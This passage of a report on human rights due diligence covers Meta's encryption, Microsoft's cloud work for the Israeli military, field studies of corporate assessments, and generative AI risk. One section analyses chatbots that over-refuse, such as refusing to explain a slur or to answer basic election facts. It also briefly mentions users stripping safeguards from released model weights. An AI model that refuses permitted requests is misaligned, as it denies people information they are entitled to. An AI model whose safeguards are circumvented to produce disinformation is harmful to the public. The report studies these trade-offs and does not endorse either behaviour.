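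Meta's case for encrypting without scanning depends on how well its other safeguards work, which outsiders cannot check without audits or detailed figures. It is also hard to tell how much BSR changed Meta's plans. Meta wrote that the proposed safeguards were broadly consistent with an approach it had announced in December 2021. Two years of discussions with BSR may have influenced that approach, or Meta may have planned to adopt it anyway.

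### The objections of child protection groups

Some child protection groups proposed that Meta offer encryption only to adults, or delay it until scanning was possible without weakening encryption. BSR replied that an adults-only service would not stop adults from sharing abuse images with each other, that Meta would struggle to verify ages, and that some teenagers need private messages for their physical safety. A delay would leave everyone's messages less secure in the meantime. These are good objections to a complete ban for teenagers or an indefinite delay, but weaker ones to a short delay while Meta tested its alternative safeguards.

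NCMEC was mainly concerned about combining encryption with a public social network, where an adult can find a child and then move the conversation to a private chat. Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, raised the same point in 2019, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld on documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico. She expected encryption on Messenger to be far worse for children than on WhatsApp, which does not help strangers find each other.

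The documents also contain an estimate that BSR did not use when it compared privacy with child protection. In February 2019, months before it hired BSR, Meta calculated that encrypting Messenger would have cut its reports to NCMEC for the previous year from 18.4 million to 6.4 million, a fall of 65 per cent. A later version added that the company would have been unable to alert the police in 600 child exploitation cases and 1,454 cases of sextortion, in which someone threatens to release sexual pictures. Reports are an imperfect measure of abuse, because many people may share the same picture, but BSR could have compared an estimate like this with the likely results of the alternative safeguards. BSR had cautioned that its conclusions depended on the accuracy and completeness of the information it received.

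Meta says the concerns of 2019 led it to develop safety features for encrypted chats before it made encryption the default on Messenger in 2023. One prevents adults from starting conversations with teenagers they do not know, and users can still report messages. NCMEC was not satisfied, and MLex reports testimony in the New Mexico trial that the quality and quantity of reports to NCMEC's tip line suffered a "severe decline" in 2024, although the witness also mentioned recent improvement. Encryption may not be the only cause. *Meta's Exploitation Reporting Needs Work, NM Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026) describes an executive of a child protection organisation blaming both encryption and continuing problems with the quality of Meta's reports.

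In March 2026 the New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that the company had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. In August a judge added $567 million and ordered new safeguards, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. The case covered much more than encryption, so it does not settle whether Meta should have encrypted Messenger. A Nevada court addressed encryption more directly in July, when it found that Meta had probably broken state law by misleading users about the risks that Messenger's encryption poses to children, according to *Суд у США визнав, що Meta могла приховувати ризики шифрування Messenger* (InternetUA, 2026).

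Meta has since reversed part of the plan. It removed encryption from Instagram's direct messages on 8 May 2026 because few people had turned it on, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*. Sifaoui (2026) points out in *Built to fail* that low use was to be expected, since Meta had offered encryption only in some regions and left users to switch it on themselves. *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety* describes the situation of domestic violence survivors, who are among those losing protection. Few survivors may have used the feature, but the number of users does not show how much it mattered to each one. Under Principle 18, removing such a protection calls for an assessment, just as introducing it did.

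### Refusing a request and answering it

A company that develops a chatbot faces a similar conflict when it decides what the model should refuse. If it trains the model to be very cautious, the model will turn away people with good reasons for asking. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to explain why a racial slur is offensive because the question contains the slur. The refusal is meant to protect people from discrimination, but it restricts the user's access to information.

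BSR applies the tests to a chatbot that refuses questions about elections. The purpose is legitimate, because false or biased answers could interfere with people's right to take part in politics. Whether refusal is necessary depends on how reliable the model is. A ban on the whole subject may be disproportionate if the model can safely give basic facts such as the date of the vote, though stricter limits may be justified in the month of an election. On non-discrimination, BSR notes that a complete ban affects all users and prevents the model from favouring a candidate, and that people can find the information elsewhere. Finding it elsewhere is harder for people whose language has few news sources, so a developer should check who depends on the model most.

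A developer can measure some of this before release, which BSR could not do for encryption. As an invented example, suppose a developer asks each of two versions of a model 1,000 questions from people who want to find spyware on their own phones, and 1,000 from people who want to install it secretly on a partner's phone. The more cautious version refuses 980 of the would-be stalkers and 400 of the possible victims. The other refuses 960 of the would-be stalkers and 50 of the possible victims. The cautious version therefore refuses 20 more would-be stalkers, but also 350 more people who may be in danger. The developer could also repeat the test in other languages to see whether the model refuses some groups more often.

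The tests do not determine how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer. In the spyware example, most people would probably prefer the less cautious version. If the 20 additional answers gave real help with making a biological weapon, the scale and scope of the possible harm would justify many more refusals. Developers can reduce the conflict by giving only vetted customers access to a model's more dangerous abilities, but BSR advises them to consider whose rights this restriction would harm.

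The rule against offsetting harm with benefits applies here too, and BSR adds that a company may not decide to tolerate a certain amount of risk. Counterbalancing is supposed to differ from offsetting because it compares one right with another, but the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. People have a recognised right to share in the benefits of science, so a developer could present almost any useful feature as a matter of rights and weigh it against the harm. The necessity test gives some protection against this, because the developer would still have to show that it could not provide the feature in a less harmful way.

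When several solutions pass the tests, BSR recommends asking the people affected to help choose between them. For the spyware questions, those people would include survivors of abuse who might ask the model for help, and people who have never used the model but whose partners might.

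## Microsoft's services and the Israeli military: harm done by a customer

Google could turn customers away before its celebrity recognition tool went on sale, but Microsoft had already worked closely with the Israeli military for decades when journalists linked its services to the war in Gaza. Microsoft had also promised not to look at what its customers stored.

### The first reports and the first review

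The war began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. By early 2025 more than 50,000 people had died in Gaza and Lebanon, according to the health ministries there.

In January 2025 journalists published details from leaked records of the Israeli military's purchases on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which rents out storage, computing power and AI models. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, dozens of units had bought Azure services, including the air force unit that manages databases of potential targets. By March 2024 the military was using 64 times as much AI on Azure as in the month before the war. Translation made up about half of the military's average AI use on Azure in the war's first year, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model about a quarter. The defence ministry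 had paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of help from Microsoft's engineers.

These records did not show what the soldiers did with the services. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reported an Israeli intelligence officer's account that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls and messages collected through mass surveillance, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The Israeli military replied that its analysts independently examined targets with senior officers, and that AI had often helped to reduce civilian casualties.

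Microsoft did not comment on either investigation. That spring, several employees interrupted a speech by its head of AI (Combs, 2025, *Microsoft Gaza accusations*). In a statement on 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said that its staff and an unnamed outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. It said they had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged selling the ministry cloud and AI services and giving the government emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

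### The stored phone calls and the second review

On 6 August 2025 +972 Magazine, the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian published a much more specific allegation, based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. According to +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure that Microsoft had customised for it. The unit had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data stored in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, but the documents did not show how much belonged to Unit 8200.

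Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but had no good reason, it looked in the recordings for an excuse. Other sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known about the surveillance. The Israeli military said it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements and followed international law. After publication, the military added that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data.

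On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave employees the first results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that the company had found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions, 50 days after the article appeared. The evidence of storage is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that Microsoft had worked with it on storing data. But Microsoft did not announce that it had found the recordings themselves, and to find them it would have had to open its customer's files.

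### What Microsoft could and could not see

In its May statement, Microsoft admitted that it cannot see how customers use software on their own servers, and that it had no view of the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. The first gap appears to have been large, because about a third of the military's purchases in the leaked records were for systems cut off from the internet. Microsoft's promise not to read customers' content created a third gap, covering files on its own machines.

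These gaps do not fully explain why the first review found nothing. Covington's team did not open customer content either. It worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which already contained evidence supporting the Guardian's report. The journalists had told Microsoft which unit, country and kind of data to look for. Smith acknowledged that some of their sources had information the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

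Microsoft could have checked earlier, without reading any files, which military units stored the most data abroad, what its engineers had built for them, and what the engineers understood the work to be for. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was running out of room for audio files, and could easily have guessed the rest. If so, some employees knew more than headquarters did, or more than they passed on. The first review's finding of "no evidence" was therefore weak, much like the workers' answers at the Bisha mine.

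### Protests, votes and new rules

In August 2025, current and former employees and activists camped at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond to demand that it stop working for the Israeli military. Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests. Investors later warned that the firings could deter staff from reporting harm. That would be a serious problem for a company that does not read its customers' data and so depends on what its employees notice.

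The September decision left most of the relationship in place, and Microsoft said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) calls the suspension an important first step and urges a review of all Microsoft's business with the Israeli authorities. At the annual meeting that December, more than 26 per cent of the shareholder vote supported a proposal for a report on how well the company's human rights due diligence worked.

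In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli business left. EFF, an American digital rights group, complained that outsiders had to infer the departure's connection with the investigation. With Amnesty, Access Now and others, it asked Microsoft to publish its findings. In June Microsoft released a short final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, reporting that Covington had completed its work and that its factual findings had not changed. The ministry had been free to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but Microsoft did not disclose the ministry's reply.

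Microsoft also announced five changes. It would strengthen its checks before signing contracts related to national security, and re-examine how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries. The second change may mean that secrecy rules had made it harder for staff in Israel to raise concerns, though Microsoft did not say so. Microsoft also promised more guidance for employees, and had already opened a channel for them to report concerns anonymously. Finally, it would periodically review its acceptable use policies. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* describes this as a check that customers comply, but Microsoft committed only to reviewing the policies and how they are applied.

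In *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), Investor Advocates for Social Justice objected that the summary gave no deadlines, did not mention remedy, and did not reveal whether the military had used the stored data to choose targets. The group also cited at least 635 active Israeli military subscriptions. Shareholders holding more than $300 million in Microsoft stock refiled the due diligence proposal for a vote on 8 December 2026. A year after the protest, organisers of the encampment were still calling on the company to cut its ties with the military (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

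### Leverage over a customer

The order in the Guiding Principles (use leverage, seek more leverage, then consider leaving) applies to customers as well as suppliers. Under the United Nations guide, the decision also depends on whether the relationship is crucial, meaning that it supplies something essential for which the company has no reasonable alternative. If the relationship is not crucial and the company's efforts to stop the abuse fail, the company should take steps to end the relationship. Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars over five years from Unit 8200, according to the leaked documents, but this was a small part of its business and the unit supplied it with nothing essential.

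A supplier usually has the most leverage before it signs a contract. It can ask what the customer wants to do, refuse to build certain features, and reserve a right to inspect or suspend. Microsoft's standard terms banned mass surveillance of civilians, but the United Nations guide warns that such clauses mean less without reasonable evidence that the other party is willing and able to honour them. Unit 8200's job is to collect communications, so its acceptance of the standard terms was weak evidence that it would honour the ban. The emergency requests for help with hostages show that Microsoft could examine a military customer's requests one by one.

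Once the service is running, the supplier has to monitor it and raise suspicious changes with the customer. A sudden increase in the use of storage or translation is a good reason to ask for an explanation, though it does not prove abuse. If the answer is inadequate, a cloud company can suspend one service while leaving others running. Suspension puts pressure on the customer without immediately ending the relationship, and can protect people while the facts are in dispute.

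Microsoft could switch off its own service but had much less power to stop the surveillance. The company noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Amazon and Google already sold cloud services to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract. The three companies would have had more leverage if they had agreed on common limits. The United Nations guide lists a company's influence over other businesses and over governments among its sources of leverage. Laws can also help, because a customer that fears an order restricting its services has a reason to accept limits it would otherwise refuse. In 2022 lawyers at Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to such orders against cloud services to Israel.

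Disabling the services could also have made Israeli civilians less safe if the recordings had helped to prevent attacks. That risk is a reason to consider a targeted alternative, such as the unit's earlier storage of suspects' calls, but it does not justify recording a whole population. Microsoft kept its cybersecurity services running, which reduced the risk to civilians who had no part in the surveillance. Its critics reply that the other military subscriptions need the same scrutiny, and Microsoft has not published a review of them.

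### Contribution or direct linkage

The military made the recordings and decided how to use them, so Microsoft did not cause the harm. Microsoft has not said whether it believes it contributed to the harm or was only directly linked to it. BSR recommends asking whether a company made the harm easier or encouraged it, and whether the company knew or should have known about the harm and failed to act. These tests come from OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), a UN human rights office paper for technology companies.

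If Microsoft sold ordinary storage to a customer that secretly broke the rules, it would normally be directly linked to the harm. Customising a product in a way that makes misuse more likely suggests that the company contributed to the harm, and the journalists' sources described engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 working together daily on the separate area of Azure. The United Nations guide gives the similar example of a company alleged to have contributed to harm by building and maintaining a detention camp where guards mistreat the inmates. Microsoft disputes the comparison on the facts, saying it was helping to secure data and did not know what the data contained.

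The evidence that Microsoft knew about the surveillance became stronger over time. For the period before 2025, it consists mainly of anonymous accounts of what staff in Israel understood. After February 2025, Microsoft had a published description of mass surveillance on Azure and warnings from its own employees, but it kept the services on until September. The available evidence better supports the view that Microsoft contributed to the surveillance during those months, and also in the earlier period if the account of the customised system is accurate. The case that it contributed to any particular airstrike is weaker, because nobody outside the military can trace a strike to a recording on Azure.

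Microsoft owes the Palestinians a remedy only if it contributed to the harm, and disabling the subscriptions did not provide one. The people whose calls the unit recorded may never learn of it, and nothing can restore the privacy of calls that intelligence officers have already heard. Microsoft could still publish Covington's findings, preserve its business records for courts, apologise, and fund an independent body to hear claims. But it could not easily tell claimants whether their calls were in the collection, since the military controls the files and may have moved them.

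### Selling access to a model, and releasing its weights

An AI developer that sells access to its model through an interface runs the model on servers it controls or rents. It can refuse a customer, limit particular functions, watch for misuse and close an account. BSR notes that developers have leverage over the companies that build applications on their models. Developers can use contracts, training and direct discussions as well as technical limits.

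Developers can still have a narrow view of how customers use their models. If a customer sends 200,000 Arabic conversations a day for translation, a filter that checks one request at a time would find nothing wrong with a conversation in which two cousins arrange dinner. The daily total and the customer's identity are much better signs of mass surveillance, so the developer needs to monitor whole accounts as well as single prompts. It can do some of this from billing records, even if it has promised not to store or read the conversations.

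A developer sees less of how customers use its model when a reseller sells it. The Israeli military bought GPT-4 through Azure, and when asked about this, OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military. The United Nations guide counts indirect business relationships, so that answer does not settle whether OpenAI was directly linked to any harm. OpenAI had also removed an explicit ban on military use from its terms in January 2024, and with it a possible ground for objecting. A developer can require its resellers to identify high-risk customers, share warning signs and suspend customers on request. These conditions are easiest to obtain before the reseller has sold anything.

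Almost all of this leverage disappears when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on private machines, where the developer cannot observe its use, just as Microsoft could not observe the use of its on-premises software. The developer has no account to close and no usage records to search, and it cannot recall the copies. A licence can prohibit surveillance, but to enforce it the developer must discover the breach and persuade a court to act. The developer can also withhold technical support and future versions, but this matters little to a user satisfied with the current one.

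The developer therefore has to do most of its due diligence before publishing the weights. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, test how easily users can strip out the safeguards, or release the model to a limited group first. BSR considers the developer of a well-protected chatbot to be only directly linked to disinformation that people produce by getting around its safeguards. That reasoning is weaker for downloadable weights if the developer knew that users could quickly remove the safeguards, because it should then have foreseen the misuse. The developer also could not use its lack of leverage over users as an excuse, since it gave up that leverage by releasing the weights.

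## What studies of many companies show about effectiveness

Most of the companies described so far had attracted journalists, protesters or lawsuits, so they are a poor guide to companies in general. Researchers have also compared hundreds of companies to examine whether they carry out due diligence, whether they publish it, and whether it reduces harm. The evidence is strongest on publication and weakest on whether due diligence reduces harm.

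### What technology companies publish

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that scores large companies on their social and environmental conduct, examined 200 technology companies in *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* (2026). It found that 77 had published principles for ethical AI, and 41 of them had included respect for human rights in those principles. No company showed that it had carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of the AI systems it developed, bought or used. Companies that claimed to do such assessments rarely disclosed whom they had considered or what they had found. Microsoft came closest, by commissioning an assessment of technology licensed to law enforcement agencies.

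The World Benchmarking Alliance had earlier counted 16 technology companies that assessed the human rights effects of their AI in 2024, up from six in 2023. It then tightened its criteria, so the fall to zero doesn't mean that 16 companies stopped. The Alliance also relies on what companies disclose, which makes the zero good evidence about what they publish but weak evidence about unpublished work, such as BSR's AI assessments.

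A second study, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Accusations and actions*, measured how often technology companies respond to allegations of abuse. Between 2013 and 2023, the Centre collected allegations from the press and campaign groups and sent more than 700 requests for a response to over 300 technology companies. It received replies to 48 per cent, a lower rate than in clothing, food or natural resources. The rate fell from 57 per cent in 2018 to 40 per cent in 2023. Apple and Telegram answered none of the 24 requests they received between them. Companies with a human rights policy replied to 62 per cent of requests, compared with 36 per cent for companies that had no human rights policy, code of conduct or transparency report. A reply can be a flat denial, so these figures measure little more than willingness to answer in public.

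### How many companies carry out each step

*Study on due diligence requirements through the supply chain* (2020), led by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law for the European Commission, surveyed 334 businesses. Just over a third said they carried out due diligence on all their human rights and environmental impacts, and another third said they did so in certain areas. Nobody checked these answers, and businesses that neglect the subject are probably less likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

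The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark relies on documents instead. Analysts read what a company has published, score it against a list of requirements, and let the company correct the draft and send more evidence. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *The state of play on business and human rights* (2024) brings together the results for 244 companies in food, clothing, mining and energy, electronics and car manufacturing. It compares each company's first and latest assessments between 2018 and 2023.

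| Step in due diligence | Companies at first assessment | Companies at latest assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies risks in its own operations | 30% | 42% |
| Assesses which risks are most salient | 32% | 32% |
| Acts on its main risks in its own operations | 16% | 18% |
| Acts on its main risks in its supply chain | 16% | 16% |

Many more companies now look for risks, but the number that act on them has barely grown. Similarly, the share of companies with a complaint channel for local communities and other outsiders rose from 41 to 66 per cent, while the share that explained how users had helped to design or review the channel fell from 8 to 6 per cent. Companies did worst on purchasing. Of 181 companies, 158 gave no evidence that they bought responsibly, for example by paying suppliers on time and avoiding last-minute changes to orders.

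The latest edition of the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark*, published in 2026, concentrates on companies that were already ahead of others in their industry, so its results do not describe business as a whole. Of the roughly 100 companies it covers, 80 per cent had improved, and the Italian energy company Eni scored 94.4 out of 100. While 87 per cent put human rights terms in their suppliers' contracts, only 39 per cent committed themselves to responsible purchasing, and just 10 per cent examined whether their own business model or strategy creates risks to people.

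The World Benchmarking Alliance also applies a shorter list of requirements to 2,000 of the world's most influential companies. It reports that 80 per cent of them scored zero on the first steps of due diligence in 2024. In the 2026 results, fewer than 7 per cent identified, assessed and acted on human rights risks in their supply chains, as Cole (2026) reports in *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us*. Some companies may do more than they disclose, but it is hard to believe that most of them do careful work without disclosing it.

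### What due diligence laws have changed

Several countries have turned parts of the Guiding Principles into law. France's 2017 law requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious abuse. People harmed by a company's failure to do so can sue. A government agency enforces Germany's 2021 law, mainly through inspections and fines. The EU adopted its own directive in 2024.

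Companies based in countries with such laws report more. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, 29 per cent of them acted on risks in their supply chains by their latest assessment, up 11 percentage points. Elsewhere the figure had fallen to 14 per cent. Cole notes that in the 2026 benchmark, companies from the United States averaged 34.1 out of 100 on due diligence, while those from Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland averaged 51.8. But Britain and Switzerland have no law as broad as the French one, so legislation cannot fully explain the difference.

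The timing also makes the effect of the laws hard to judge. Germany's law came into force in January 2023, after the latest assessments of the food, electronics and car companies. Japanese companies more than doubled their use of every step, and the Alliance credits voluntary guidelines that the Japanese government issued in September 2022. That was too late to explain much of the improvement in the three industries that the Alliance last assessed that year. Governments may also be more willing to pass these laws where unions, investors and voters are already pressing companies to act.

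All these comparisons measure what companies report, not whether fewer workers were injured or fewer families lost their land. Researchers could use the German law to study such outcomes, because it applied from 2023 to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany and from 2024 to those with at least 1,000. They could compare injuries and unpaid wages at the suppliers of companies just above and just below these thresholds. They would also need to follow workers whose factories lost orders, since a buyer can reduce its legal risk by dropping a supplier and leave the workers worse off.

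### The Kayelekera mine, 2009 to 2015

Assessments of large infrastructure projects rarely continue beyond construction, according to *Assessing corporate project impacts in changeable contexts*. The Kayelekera uranium mine in northern Malawi is an exception. NomoGaia, a US research group, first assessed it in 2009 and early 2010, then returned in October 2010, 2013 and 2015. Kendyl Salcito, one of the assessors, explains in Lacuna's *Human rights and business* that the group chooses its own projects and relies on small donations.

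Paladin Energy, an Australian company, began developing the mine in 2005 beside a scattered farming community of about 300 people with no electricity or proper road. By 2009, when production started, about 3,000 people lived there, many of them looking for work.

*Rights incorporated* (Salcito, 2015) describes how NomoGaia scores a project. Assessors work through about 300 topics, such as wages and water quality. They rate each effect of the project 1, 3 or 5 for intensity, which combines how much the effect changes one person's life with how far the company is responsible for it. They also rate it 1, 3 or 5 for extent, which is how widely it spreads among the people concerned. They multiply the two numbers and add a plus or minus sign to get the topic's score. The rating for each right is the average of its scores and can run from −25 to +25. Ratings below −12 are red, other clearly negative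 ratings are orange, and those in a narrow band around zero are yellow. Ratings above that band are green up to 12 and blue beyond it.

A company gets no credit for being slightly better than an abusive norm. If local wages are too low to live on and a mine pays slightly more, but still not enough to live on, the rating stays negative.

Averaging is the method's main weakness. Suppose a mine poisons a whole village's wells (−25) but scores +9 on each of four other health topics, such as vaccination. The average is +2.2, so the right to health is rated green. NomoGaia gives separate ratings when one group gains and another loses, but this does not help if the same villagers drink the water and receive the vaccines. The Guiding Principles rule out this kind of offsetting. The score also does not reflect whether the harm can be remedied.

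At Kayelekera, health and education improved most. In 2009 the mine had no HIV policy, although it was drawing young workers into an area that had been too remote for an epidemic. By October 2010 Paladin was driving hospital staff to the site every month to provide treatment. It had also supplied water to the nearest clinic and helped to expand the school, where enrolment had more than tripled since 2006. Ratings had risen for every right except the right to a clean environment. When HIV drugs ran out across Malawi in 2011, the clinic had enough to keep treating its patients, thanks to Paladin.

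Then the price of uranium collapsed after the Fukushima disaster. Paladin raised wages by less than inflation and laid off workers who had borrowed from local banks and then could not repay. To save money, it also stopped treating its roads against dust. Traffic from a new coal mine added to the dust, and clouds of it reached roadside traders and the primary school.

By 2015 the Kayelekera mine had stopped producing and its workforce had fallen from over 1,000 to just over 200. *Kayelekera HRIA Monitoring Summary* (Salcito and Wielga, 2015) nevertheless judged the mine's effects generally positive compared with life before it opened. Paladin was still paying five of the primary school's ten teachers and had agreed to build a full clinic.

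Paladin had not published its environmental data, although NomoGaia had urged it to in every assessment since 2009. Residents had good reason to want the data. *Impact of the Kayelekera uranium mine, Malawi* (EJOLT, 2015) reports that a French laboratory tested a stream below the pit in May 2012 and found 65 becquerels of uranium per litre, against 1.4 before the mine opened. Mine staff told Salcito and Wielga that they had discovered the contamination that year and diverted the stream into a lined pond, but Paladin did not tell the public about either. Much of the laboratory's other data supported the company's claim that the rivers and wells were safe, so Paladin would probably have calmed more fears than it raised by publishing its own.

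### Why it is hard to show that due diligence reduces harm

Repeated visits to Kayelekera showed what changed and roughly when, but not how much Paladin would have done without the assessment. The company had begun teaching people about HIV before the assessment, and the government was expanding treatment with international money. Nobody had measured how common HIV was in the village at the start, so Salcito could not tell whether Paladin's programme slowed its spread. NomoGaia also lacked a comparison village with similar mining but no assessment.

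Improvements that follow an assessment may also have another cause. At a tree plantation in Tanzania, NomoGaia found that the owner, the Norwegian company Green Resources, paid workers too little to live on and housed them three to a bed. It warned that local anger could lead to violence or arson. The company ignored the findings. Some months later, arson damaged more than 100 hectares of its trees. Soon afterwards, the company raised wages, revived the union and improved the housing. NomoGaia had told Green Resources what to change, but the fire may have persuaded it to act.

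Studies that compare many companies still have the problem that willing companies select themselves. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that companies whose investors pressed them on human rights improved 15 per cent faster than others, and that 90 per cent of the fastest improvers had answered its researchers' queries at least twice. The pressure and the conversations may have worked, or companies that already meant to improve may have been more willing to talk. A company that answers queries can also raise its score by sending documents the analysts had missed, without changing how it treats people.

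Counting allegations is no better as a measure of harm. The Alliance reviewed 870 serious allegations made since 2018. In mining and energy, the share that concerned health and safety fell from 34 to 16 per cent between the first and latest assessments. That could mean fewer accidents, or more allegations about other things. If a company opens a complaint channel that workers trust, the number of complaints should rise at first even while conditions improve. The Alliance warns that abuse may be occurring even where no one has alleged it.

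Better studies are possible. A company that plans to assess 40 factories cannot visit them all at once. It could start with any factory where it already knows of severe harm, then assess the rest in random order. Independent researchers would measure injuries and unpaid wages at all 40 from the beginning and use the factories still waiting as the comparison group. This would be much harder for a mine, because no other mine is similar enough to compare it with.

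None of the studies described here tracked harm to people across many companies, before and after due diligence, with a comparison group, so they cannot show how much harm due diligence prevents on average, or whether it prevents any. The cases of Kayelekera and Google's celebrity software make it plausible that an assessment sometimes helps if the company wants to act on it.

### Criticisms and replies

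Ingrid Landau warned in *Human Rights Due Diligence and the Risk of Cosmetic Compliance* (2019) that companies can satisfy a due diligence requirement with policies and reports while carrying on much as before. The benchmark figures are consistent with her warning, since paperwork has grown much faster than action. Defenders of due diligence reply that paperwork is a necessary start. Companies that improved their management systems, such as by training staff and making a senior manager responsible, also tended to improve in other areas. The World Benchmarking Alliance linked 47 per cent of the variation in those other improvements to better management systems. But both sets of scores come largely from what companies say about themselves, so some of the link may reflect better reporting. Lawmakers could address Landau's objection more directly by requiring evidence of results, such as the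 amount of withheld wages that workers got back.

Björn Fasterling, a law professor at the French business school EDHEC, argued in *Human Rights Due Diligence as Risk Management* (2017) that a company that handles human rights through its ordinary risk system tends to manage the trouble that angry people could cause it and overlook the harm to those people. Even NomoGaia did this to some extent. In the method Salcito describes, a red rating meant a harm so severe that it endangered the project's success. By 2015 the definition mentioned only severe harm to the right.

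Managers respond to threats to the business, as those at Green Resources did after the fire, and human rights staff should use this. But appeals to business risk help only people who can make trouble for the company. A company should therefore rank harms by their severity to people first, and bring in the business risk afterwards, when it needs to persuade its managers to spend money.

Critics also distrust assessors paid by the company they assess, since a consultancy that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Barrick's own reviewer was nevertheless harsh about how the Porgera programme had treated its claimants, and the Marlin contract denied Goldcorp any right to edit the report. Independence can also reduce a company's cooperation. Because Paladin and Green Resources had not commissioned NomoGaia's work, their staff gave it only minimal support, and Salcito thought they might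 have felt less need to follow its advice. An outside body could choose the assessor and set the terms while the company paid, which would remove much of the conflict of interest and keep the company involved.

Companies often consult affected people without giving them any power over decisions. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2022* (2022) found that fewer than 5 per cent of companies involved affected people in deciding how to address the risks to them. At Kayelekera, unemployed job seekers complained that NomoGaia's draft findings neglected them, and the assessors held another meeting to correct this, but no resident could make Paladin release its water data. Companies are also starting to use AI to find and rank risks in their supply chains, and Galit Sarfaty argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Accountability by Algorithm* (2026) that this gives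 consultation even less weight.

Companies can answer that the Guiding Principles call for meaningful consultation, not a veto, and that affected groups often want different things. A village may want a road that its neighbours oppose. This reply is fair in many cases but weaker on indigenous land, where international standards call for consent. A company could also give affected groups powers short of a veto by promising to publish what they told it, to answer each demand by a fixed date, and to let an outside panel settle disputes over information.

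Aftab and Saboya (2026) make a last criticism in *Defining ‘Human Rights Harm’ in Practice*: no court has yet decided how much care a parent company must take to prevent human rights harm abroad. Yousuf Aftab, who reviewed the Porgera programme and is now a partner at a law firm, and Maria Luisa Saboya are both lawyers who advise companies. Judges have mostly ruled only on whether a parent company owes foreign claimants any duty at all. Treaties written for states are of limited help. The right to health, for example, does not specify how much dust a mining company may let drift over a school. As a result, Aftab and Saboya expect similar companies to treat the same risk very differently, and regulators and rating agencies to judge them inconsistently. They propose using the Guiding Principles as the standard, together with definitions of harm drawn from international law.

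Companies know that forced labour is wrong without a court ruling, so uncertainty about borderline cases does not excuse them in the clearest ones. Due diligence laws also impose some duties that do not depend on judges developing a standard. A precise standard could even do harm if companies did no more than it required. But the lack of one hurts claimants more than companies. A worker who sues cannot know what a judge would have expected the company to do, which makes it riskier to refuse a modest settlement. Each case that settles leaves the question open for the next worker.

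## Scoring severity for generative AI: BSR's 2025 assessment

NomoGaia averages its scores for each right, which can hide a severe harm behind several small benefits. BSR uses a different scoring table, published in its February 2025 guide to impact assessment. The guide is part of a series that accompanies BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), which traces harm through the companies and people that make, sell and use generative AI products.

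### Who took part and what the assessment covers

BSR drew on its own unpublished assessments of generative AI products from the previous two years. It also interviewed researchers, civil society organisations and people from every part of the industry. Staff at OpenAI and Google advised on the study, as did people from the OECD and civil society groups. BSR turned to academics and civil society organisations for the perspective of the billions of people the technology could affect. The study is therefore a better guide to how companies build the technology than to how people experience its harms.

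BSR had already produced three papers on the subject with B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies. One argues for applying the Guiding Principles to generative AI, another describes what companies already do, and the third classifies the human rights risks connected to the technology. BSR acknowledges that the UN, AI companies and academics had already identified many or all of the harms in its own study. The study's main addition is to connect each harm to the decisions that can lead to it.

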